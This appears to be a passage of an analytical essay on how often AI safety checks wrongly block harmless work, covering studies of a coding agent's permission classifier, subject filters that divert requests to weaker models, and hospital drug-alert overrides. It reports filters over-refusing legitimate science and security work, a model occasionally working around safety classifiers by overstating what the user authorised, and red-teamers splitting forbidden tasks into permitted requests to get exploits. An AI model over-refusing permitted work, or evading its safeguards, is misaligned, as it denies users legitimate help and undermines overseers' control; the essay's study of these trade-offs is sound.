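Two other figures from the post also don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless calls. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but this figure combines correct and wrongful denials. At a wrongful denial rate of 0.4% per call, and with independent errors, wrongful denials alone would produce that share if a session averaged about 26 checked calls. Anthropic also hardened the classifier after Apollo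 Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but the post does not report how the change affected harmless calls.

The alternative to auto mode can be no permission checks at all, rather than careful human review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. People pay attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Asking them about fewer, more important actions might therefore work better than asking about every command.

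### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher error rates. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request covered some targets but not others with similar names. For example, one request reads "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", on a system that also contains other people's jobs.

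| Actions that changed something | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The other 93 actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without review. For example, when the agent could not find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the list of files instead. A programmer can undo such an edit in an ordinary project, but here the list represented real data.

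These rates do not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic measured its false-positive rate on everyday calls, most of them presumably easy to judge, while Ji and colleagues chose borderline cases and left out every action that only reads information. They say the two sets of results are not comparable. They also counted each retry as a separate action, which increased the number of wrongful vetoes. Service restarts, where the agent often repeated a blocked command, accounted for 13 of the 22 wrongful vetoes.

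Part of the 31.9% also reflects a disagreement about what counts as consent. The benchmark treats "could use attention" as permission to cancel the user's job, but under Anthropic's rule, vague wording authorises nothing. Vetoing the cancellation is wrongful because it would have done no harm, but the classifier would have applied its rule as intended.

The classifier was stricter when more was at stake. For low-risk targets, auto mode blocked 9.2% of harmless actions and missed 88.1% of harmful ones. For high-risk targets, such as live services, it blocked 34.8% of harmless actions and missed 74.7% of harmful ones. A larger H justifies a lower threshold, but the number of wrongful vetoes rose by 10 and the number of correct ones by 11. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of denying them.

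These vetoes had little effect on the results. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks. Service restarts improved most, from 14 of 32 tasks to 19, even though they had the most wrongful vetoes. But the classifier correctly blocked only one action in that group, so much of the improvement may be due to chance. The study used one model and ran each request once.

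### Later measurements

Two other teams have since measured wrongful vetoes. Sharma and colleagues gave auto mode 316 calls that the office tasks in AgentDojo permitted. It refused between 4 and 8 of them in each of three runs, while four other monitors using the same underlying model refused between 17 and 102. Auto mode also allowed 30% of the calls that the tasks did not need, weighted by potential harm, compared with 8% to 11% for the other monitors. Auto mode reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 92.4% to 89.0%.

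Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built pairs of coding tasks with the same request and the same command. In one task of each pair, the program the command started would secretly delete or overwrite a file, and in the other it was harmless. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the 102 harmless tasks, and harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's product may perform differently.

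| Test of auto mode | Harmless cases | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 calls by its employees | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | 69 checked actions on ambiguous tasks | 31.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 316 calls on office tasks | 1.3–2.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 coding tasks | 3.9% |

All four rates concern harmless actions, but none of these tests checked whether a blocked action was better than what the agent did instead.

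On a second benchmark, Wu and colleagues' agent completed 57.4% of tasks safely with no approval step and 44.0% under auto mode. The auto mode runs also used different software to operate the agent, so vetoes don't account for all of that drop. With the researchers' own monitor in the same software, the agent completed 45.5% of tasks safely.

That monitor, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects before deciding whether to keep the result. On the paired tasks, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands when it had only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it also had the record of effects. Harmful outcomes also fell, from 17.6% to 7.8%. An unusual command with harmless effects could pass this test even if nobody had foreseen it. But Caper can undo only changes inside the copy, so it must cut off network access during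 the trial run and cannot test an e-mail or a bank transfer.

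## The request filters on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has filters that check the subject of each request, whereas auto mode checks what an agent is about to do. The filters send requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, because Fable's help could be dangerous if the user meant to attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. They do not assess whether Fable's answer would be right, so they redirect routine and original questions on the same subject alike.

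Anthropic also offers the same model to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted. It has run both versions on the same tasks and measured how much better the blocked work was than its replacement, which most studies of wrongful vetoes don't measure.

### From a flagged request to a weaker answer

The filters are classifiers, as in auto mode. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Another safeguard concerned the development of advanced AI models, and Anthropic at first hid its effects from users.

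The cybersecurity filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the version released in September. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained for this purpose then examines that traffic, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

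The fallback depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests at launch, and users saw a notice about the switch. The conversation then stays with the older model until the user switches back, when the filter may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

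Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which hired specialists break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Low-risk dual use includes testing encryption protocols for research, and benign use includes debugging and secure coding. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited and high-risk requests and no benign ones. It also deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests.

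Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. It is conservative in the sense used earlier, but it also protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak moves the boundary only slightly, the user gets help only with requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. A braking rule doesn't need this kind of margin because nobody disguises obstacles to stop the car from detecting them.

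### One filter, many rates

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that outside testers met the filters more often. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 on the share of trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

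| Use of Fable 5 | Unit | Diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, early data | Session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general index | Task | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult questions in many subjects | Question | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Trial | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | Task | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Question | Nearly 100% |

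The 5% includes real attempts at misuse and does not show how many sessions were harmless, so it is not a false-positive rate. The benchmark figures are closer to one, because answering a tester's exam question does no harm.

Most of the spread comes from differences in subject matter. Science questions caused most of the fallbacks on the Artificial Analysis index, and on Agents' Last Exam the filter flagged science tasks as "cybersecurity or biology". An average over all users doesn't show this. Suppose 4% of sessions belong to biologists and security specialists, and the filter interrupts all of those sessions but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 4 + 0.96 = 4.96%, under 5%, even though the specialists can never finish a session with the model they chose.

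As with agent monitors, the filter's measured rate depends on the unit counted. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which a single agent or a team of agents must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. At least one turn went to the older fallback model in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns did. Either figure is a fair measure of how often the filter fires. Fable evidently resumed work after most interruptions in that test. In Anthropic's apps, a single flag early in the conversation would have left the fallback model to do the rest unless the user switched back.

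### How the fallback changes the cost

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways. One score included the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in place of blocked ones, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

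On the science questions, Fable ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter blocked, and 94th when blocked questions counted as wrong. The 37.6-point gap consists of blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Fable scored 93.2% with the fallback, so the filter can have lowered that score by at most 6.8 points. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points, presumably because few of its tasks involve the filtered subjects. A company that chose a model by the index alone would therefore not learn that its chemists might get refusals.

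In the formula for when a veto is worthwhile, G depends on the fallback. Suppose Fable's answer is worth 10 to a user, Opus 4.8's answer is worth 9, and blocking a harmful request saves 1,000. Refusing outright loses 10, so a veto is worthwhile when the chance that the request is harmful exceeds about 1%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 loses only 1, which lowers that threshold to about 0.1% and justifies a much stricter filter. But Anthropic says that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the fallback is the weakest substitute on the tasks for which people would most want Fable.

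On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did without interruption, against 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Its pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted partway through, but those tasks may have been harder, so the drop may not be entirely due to the filter. If the filter diverted 35% of tasks, these rates would give a combined score of 21.0%. The evaluators reported 22.0%, so they probably did not count the same tasks for each figure.

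Anthropic's own tests give a cleaner comparison because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos and 15 times with Fable. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Of the previous versions, Mythos 5 also scored higher, at 45% to Fable 5's 42%.

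This is direct evidence that the filter blocked better work, not just harmless work. The average also understates the loss on each blocked attempt. If the filter diverted about a fifth of Fable 5.1's attempts, as the earlier filter did on Terminal-Bench in June, each diverted attempt became about 24 points less likely to succeed. But the blocked work was better because a stronger model did it, and the scores do not show whether the work used unusual methods.

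In cybersecurity, the fallback recovers none of Fable's advantage. The filter fired throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 in this area. The filter is meant to have this effect on offensive techniques, but defenders also get no benefit from the newer model when their legitimate work triggers the filter.

Switching models also made several scores slightly worse when Anthropic repeated its audit of Fable 5.1's behaviour with the filters on, because the conversation continued with a less well-behaved model, though one less able to help with anything dangerous. Separately, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.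 These workarounds are examples of the later loss that Ray's term Γ adds to the formula.

### Retuning from June to November

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology requests. Its earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened them because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and the models had become good enough at laboratory science to provide it. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

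Anthropic changed the AI-development safeguard first, within two days. According to the system card, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

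That trade-off is real, but secrecy also removes the usual way of finding wrongful vetoes. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may trust it or blame the model, and either way won't report an error. Outsiders therefore could not easily check Anthropic's statement that hidden safeguards have very few false positives.

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced Fable's return on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging,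 though Anthropic did not publish how many more.

Anthropic reported that the tighter filter prevented little direct harm. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, but if those tests are right, H was close to zero for the behaviour the filter newly blocked. The filter's benefit was that the whole model became available again, and even many wrongful vetoes of debugging requests were a small loss compared with continued suspension.

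The next revision loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing across its products. The classifier learns from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules.

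Fable could then interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and support more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. The 85% reduction counts all fallbacks, including any correct ones. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the post gives no miss rate. By August the fallback model for biology was also newer, Opus 5, so the remaining wrongful vetoes do less harm.

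In September, Fable 5.1 introduced a narrower cybersecurity filter. Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders, but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. The new filter wrongly blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's, and it caught every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test.

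A filter that judges requests by subject can miss a forbidden task that is split into permitted requests, and the coverage test does not capture this weakness. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each permitted because they were defensive or educational. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but each time a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone. If that stops being true, blocking such requests would also block the ordinary ones they resemble.

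Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation after responding. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Fable 5 these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so neither rate measures actual harm. A false alarm at this stage has no immediate effect on the user, who has already received the answer that a filter making the same error would have blocked. The team has used the results to improve the other classifiers.

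The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9 and keeps the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 in most applications and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks written by scientists, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Scores on that benchmark had standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points when Anthropic tested the previous version, so the 0.7-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. It also doesn't show that the filter's effect has shrunk from the earlier 5.1 points, because the tasks are different.

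### The dispute over the strict launch

Anthropic's main argument is that holding Fable back until the biology filter was precise would have kept it from everyone for weeks or months. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline. Even the biologists lost little compared with a delay, since they could not have used Fable in either case and still had Opus 4.8.

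This argument supports launching with a broad filter more than it supports any particular breadth, because almost any filter, even one that blocks far more than it needs to, is better than no release. It also weakens with time, because the filter avoids a delay of only weeks or months. The stronger reason for blocking so much biology is the size of H. Anthropic judged that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. With a loss that large, the threshold for blocking is very low, particularly when the fallback is good. Nobody has published an estimate of p, the chance that a flagged request is harmful.

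Some of the critics' complaints concern plain errors. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, drawing on The Register, lists bug reports about harmless messages, including a refusal to edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect", which would contain cybersecurity terms but pose no danger.

Others object to what the filters cover. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its views. Its main criticism is of the hidden safeguard on AI development. Willison welcomed the decision to make that safeguard visible, but would rather Anthropic had dropped the category. Anthropic has kept the category and now says it covers a narrow set of tasks, such as building infrastructure to train models across many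 machines.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises a difficulty in comparing models. Scores measured without the filters describe a model the public cannot use, but scores measured with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic retunes the filters. Publishing both scores, with the fallback rate and the date, would solve most of this problem. Developers can already use the two Vals scores to see what to expect with and without a fallback.

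Some wrongful vetoes will remain however well Anthropic writes the rules, because a criminal and a scientist can make the same request. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Their questions would have looked much like a poisoner's. A filter cannot reliably tell from the text who is asking and under what authority. Anthropic therefore runs verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for looser filters, and it had expanded both by the time it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The programmes improve the information used to make the decision instead of changing the threshold. They are least helpful to someone outside those professions who has one good question about toxins and no reason to apply.

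## Hospital drug alerts that prescribers can override

Hospital prescribing software mostly issues soft alerts, which warn a doctor who is ordering a drug but let the doctor proceed. The final decision rests with a trained person who knows the patient, so a wrongful alert that the doctor overrides wastes only a few seconds. Researchers have studied these alerts for more than twenty years, and several teams have reviewed patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to override them. Few people have done similar reviews for AI monitors.

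### How the software checks an order

When a doctor orders a drug, the software looks it up in several tables. The interaction table lists pairs of drugs that can be harmful together, and the software checks the new drug against each of the patient's other drugs. It also compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies and existing orders for the same or a similar drug. Hospitals commonly buy these tables from a supplier and then edit them. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices in Boston that used about 5,000 interaction rules, which a committee had drawn from commercial databases and approved.

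These practices ranked each interaction by severity. Level 1 interactions were life-threatening, and the alert was a hard stop that required the doctor to stop one of the two drugs. Level 2 interactions were likely to cause serious injury, but the doctor could override the alert by choosing a reason from a list. Level 3 interactions were less dangerous, and their alerts did not interrupt the doctor.

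An interaction table records what two drugs can do to patients in general. Candesartan, which lowers blood pressure, and spironolactone, a diuretic, can both raise blood potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm if it gets too high. But cardiologists often prescribe the two together for heart failure and monitor potassium with blood tests. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, use this pair as an example of an alert that is correct about the drugs but irrelevant to a patient whose potassium is normal. According to NEJM Journal Watch, intensive care doctors dismiss the vast majority of interaction alerts because the actual risk is low or the patient needs the combination to treat a critical condition.

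Allergy checks also flag drugs related to the one that caused the patient's recorded allergy. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Only 9.7% concerned the drug that had caused the recorded allergy. Another 65.8% concerned a drug of the same class, such as codeine for a patient allergic to morphine, and the rest concerned more distantly related drugs.

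Suppliers probably have little reason to leave out a doubtful drug pair, because an omission might contribute to a death, while an unnecessary entry takes up a few seconds of each doctor's time.

### From override rates to wrongful alerts

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, reviewed 34 studies of interaction alerts, 22 of them from the United States. Doctors overrode between 55% and 98% of the alerts. In the largest study, which covered 3.1 million alerts at ten sites, they overrode 91%.

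*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) covers every interaction and allergy alert in a large teaching hospital system over four days. The 461 physicians entered 18,354 orders, received 2,455 alerts and overrode 93% of them. The rate was slightly higher for interactions (95.1%) than for allergies (90.9%), and experienced physicians overrode alerts about as often as those in training. The hospitals had already worked intensively to reduce unnecessary alerts.

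Since doctors also dismiss correct alerts, somebody has to judge the overrides to estimate how many alerts were wrongful. Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, did this for three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. If both figures apply to the same mix of alerts, the share that doctors appropriately overrode was

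0.733 × 0.60 ≈ 0.44.

Doctors correctly dismissed about 44% of alerts as wrongful, dismissed another 29% or so that were correct, and accepted the remaining 27%. The 44% is a better estimate of wrongful alerts than the 73.3% override rate because it excludes the doctors' mistakes. It is still a minimum, since some of the accepted alerts may also have been wrongful. If all of them were, the wrongful share would be 71%. The precision of the alerts was therefore between 29% and 56%.

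The figure is higher in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors there override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate, so by the same calculation at least 76% of the alerts are wrongful.

Doctors accept some clinically irrelevant alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, reviewers examined 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden (85%) were irrelevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share would be lower for alerts in general.

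Soft alerts could do the most harm to good prescribing when doctors accept them. Overriding an alert takes seconds, but a doctor who accepts a mistaken alert may replace the best drug with a worse one. In an override study, that counts as a success. Villa Zapata and colleagues found little information in the 34 studies even about harm to patients who received the flagged drugs. To find out whether a flagged drug was better than its replacement, researchers would have to compare patients who received each.

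### Which alerts are wrong

Nanji and colleagues found very large differences between types of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Switch to a drug on the hospital's approved list | 82.5% |
| Switch because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Switch because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

Doctors at this hospital were almost always right to override duplicate-drug alerts but almost always wrong to override kidney alerts, so loosening every rule equally would have been a mistake.

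These figures come from an older system that the hospital had built itself, and they may not hold elsewhere. Shah, Amato and Garlo (2021), in *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides in the inpatient setting*, studied kidney alerts in a commercial system for a year and found the reverse. Doctors overrode every alert, and reviewers considered nearly all of the alerts inappropriate. A hospital has to audit its own rules to know which ones to remove.

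Whether an override counts as appropriate also depends on who is judging. Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. Their first screening relied on lists of drug pairs, much as the software does. For example, they considered it inappropriate to combine the antidepressant fluoxetine with the migraine drug sumatriptan, because the pair can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the body. A specialist's deliberate choice could therefore be judged inappropriate in this screening for the same reason that it triggered the alert.

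An appropriate override may still do harm. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 4.3% of appropriate overrides and 9.4% of inappropriate ones. The reviewers' judgements tracked danger, but imperfectly, so the 44% estimates the share of alerts that a reviewer would have let the doctor dismiss, rather than the share of orders that were harmless.

### The very severe alerts in Leuven

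*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) evaluated two years of alerts at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, where doctors and pharmacists sort drug interactions into three groups. A "very severe" interaction triggers an alert that the doctor can override only by typing a reason and entering a password. A "severe" one produces a pop-up that needs no reason, and the rest appear in a bar that the doctor may consult.

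Doctors wrote 4.2 million prescriptions, which set off 38,409 very severe alerts, and they overrode 88.2% of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of these overrides and saw no need to act in 96.8% of cases. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 85% of the alerts were unnecessary. That figure may be somewhat too high, since it includes cases where the doctor had arranged monitoring, perhaps because of the alert. The unnecessary alerts interrupted only about 0.8% of prescriptions, so the alerts had low precision but a very low false-positive rate, as in the invented example at the start.

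Half of the alerts (49.8%) were for one of the newer anticoagulants (blood thinners) ordered with another anticoagulant. Taking both can cause serious bleeding. But the software flagged any two interacting drugs ordered within seven days of each other, and most of these patients were switching from one to the other. Among 8,159 such overrides, pharmacists found only 88 patients (1.1%) who were still taking both. Doctors had overridden the alerts for these patients, but they accepted the pharmacist's advice in all 88 cases.

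Another 31.8% of alerts concerned two drugs that can each lengthen the QT interval, an electrocardiogram measurement linked to dangerous heart rhythms. The software did not use the patient's own measurement. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.7% of the overrides they reviewed, either because the interval was too long or because nobody had recorded it while the patient was on both drugs.

Some less common alerts were right more often. When doctors overrode a warning about combining a cholesterol-lowering statin with certain antibiotics, pharmacists recommended a change in 12.6% of cases.

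### A system with few alerts and few justified overrides

MedGuard, a system in Taiwan that checks whether a drug fits the patient's recorded diagnoses, has produced results unlike any of these. Poly, Islam and Li report in *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System* that it issued 1,409 alerts on about 52,650 outpatient prescriptions at a Taipei teaching hospital in January 2021, a rate of 2.67%. Doctors overrode 38.7% of the alerts. Two of the researchers checked 500 of these overrides against standard references and judged only 2.2% appropriate. On these figures, doctors appropriately overrode fewer than 1% of all alerts, compared with 44% at Nanji and colleagues' hospital.

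The low override rate depends heavily on what the study counted as acceptance. It counted about 570 alerts as accepted even though the doctor did not change the drug. According to the summed department results, doctors changed the drug after only 72 alerts, or 5%. If the study had counted every unchanged prescription as an override, its rate would have been about 95%, as high as almost any in Villa Zapata and colleagues' review.

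The reviewers' judgements of the overrides are also open to doubt. One alert concerned a cholesterol drug for a man whose listed diagnoses were an enlarged prostate and difficulty urinating. Such an alert may mean that the drug is wrong or that nobody entered the diagnosis that justifies it. In the second case, a reviewer who compares the drug with the listed diagnoses would call a correct prescription inappropriate. All three authors, including the two who judged the overrides, were affiliated with the company that makes MedGuard. The study is reasonable evidence that a system can issue few alerts, but weaker evidence that nearly all of them were right.

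### Do frequent alerts make doctors stop reading them?

Doctors lose little time to wrongful alerts. If each very severe alert in Leuven had taken 20 seconds (an invented figure), all 38,409 would have taken about 213 hours over two years, in a hospital with almost 2,000 beds. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite evidence that prescribing software with such checks roughly halves the risk of medication errors. The main argument against wrongful alerts is that doctors who see too many of them develop alert fatigue, which means they stop reading alerts and dismiss the correct ones too.

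The Alabama data fit this account. Doctors there overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts and 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record that the patient had. Doctors who weighed each alert would presumably have been more cautious with the second group. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often anticipated a false alert and picked a meaningless reason to override it. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites another study of allergy alerts, in which the override rate was 86.3% and rose over time.

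Bryant and colleagues tested whether alert fatigue leads physicians who receive more alerts to override a larger share of them, and found no support for it. The number of alerts a physician received accounted for only 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03), which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day. Bryant and colleagues concluded that fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides and that the premises of interaction alerts needed rethinking.

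That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. If each of the 461 physicians had been a separate data point, an R² of 0.03 would have given a p-value of about 0.0002. A p-value of 0.41 corresponds to about 25 data points, so the researchers probably compared groups of physicians or a small subset, and they could have missed a moderate link. When almost everyone overrides more than 90% of alerts, there is also little variation to explain. And four days is too short to observe a habit that may have formed over years.

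The share of alerts that are wrong may explain overriding better than the number of alerts does. A physician who has learned that nine alerts in ten are useless has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too, even if it is the only one that day. Colleagues using the same software would learn the same thing, so comparing them would show no effect. Poly and colleagues cite research that found no link between overriding and a doctor's workload, and attribute overriding mainly to excessive and repeated alerts. Repetition was common in Alabama, where the average patient with an allergy alert had 11 in a year.

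A comparison between hospitals also suggests that alert volume is not the main cause of overrides. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals and its application* describes a short set of rules that produced 18,666 alerts on 2.7 million orders. Doctors overrode only 15% of those alerts.

| System | Alerts per 100 orders | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and colleagues' hospitals | 13.4 | 93% |
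| MedGuard in Taipei | 2.7 | 39% |
| Leuven, very severe alerts only | 0.9 | 88% |
| Short Chinese rule set | 0.7 | 15% |

Leuven and the Chinese hospital had similar alert rates but very different override rates. The comparison is rough, because the rules differ and Leuven's doctors also saw pop-ups for less severe interactions, but it suggests that cutting the number of alerts isn't enough to make doctors pay attention to them. Slight and colleagues came to a similar view after studying practices that had already removed many false alerts. Doctors there still overrode 60% of the level 2 alerts, including some that were likely to prevent serious injury.

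### Ranking alerts and removing poor rules

The simplest way to tune the checks is to interrupt doctors only for the most dangerous drug interactions. The best test of this took place in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. NEJM Journal Watch reports that a panel of intensive care doctors and pharmacists had considered only 62% of the interaction alerts clinically relevant. The new system showed alerts only for high-risk combinations, and the units adopted it one after another in random order.

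Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 per 1,000 drug administrations before the change to 26.2 after it. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* also reports that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff more often monitored the remaining high-risk combinations properly.

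Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. For the other four, the trial compared selected alerts with no alerts, so the 12% figure does not isolate the benefit of removing poor alerts. The trial also counted risky drug combinations, not injuries. Some of these patients may have needed the combination, and a doctor's decision to avoid it could have left them worse off.

Hospitals can also switch off whole groups of rules. Before introducing its prescribing software, Erlangen University Hospital in Germany switched off 12 of the 19 checking modules and set three others to show alerts only on request. Bauer and colleagues then examined 160 patients and still found 1,799 alerts. Pharmacists checked the 609 that the software classed as severe and 38 about duplicate drugs. They rated 82.7% of these 647 alerts correct in content, but only 105 (16%) mattered to the patient.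 The hospital had no earlier count for comparison, so the reduction in alerts is unknown, as is any effect on harm.

A single bad rule can account for a large share of overrides. In the Chinese hospital, one rule concerned the liquid used to dissolve esomeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, for injection. Doctors overrode 1,239 of its 1,261 alerts, and those overrides made up 44% of the total. Removing the rule would have cut the number of alerts by 7% and the override rate from 15% to 9%. Override rates can help identify rules to inspect, but they aren't enough to decide whether to delete a rule, because doctors sometimes dismiss correct alerts just as consistently.

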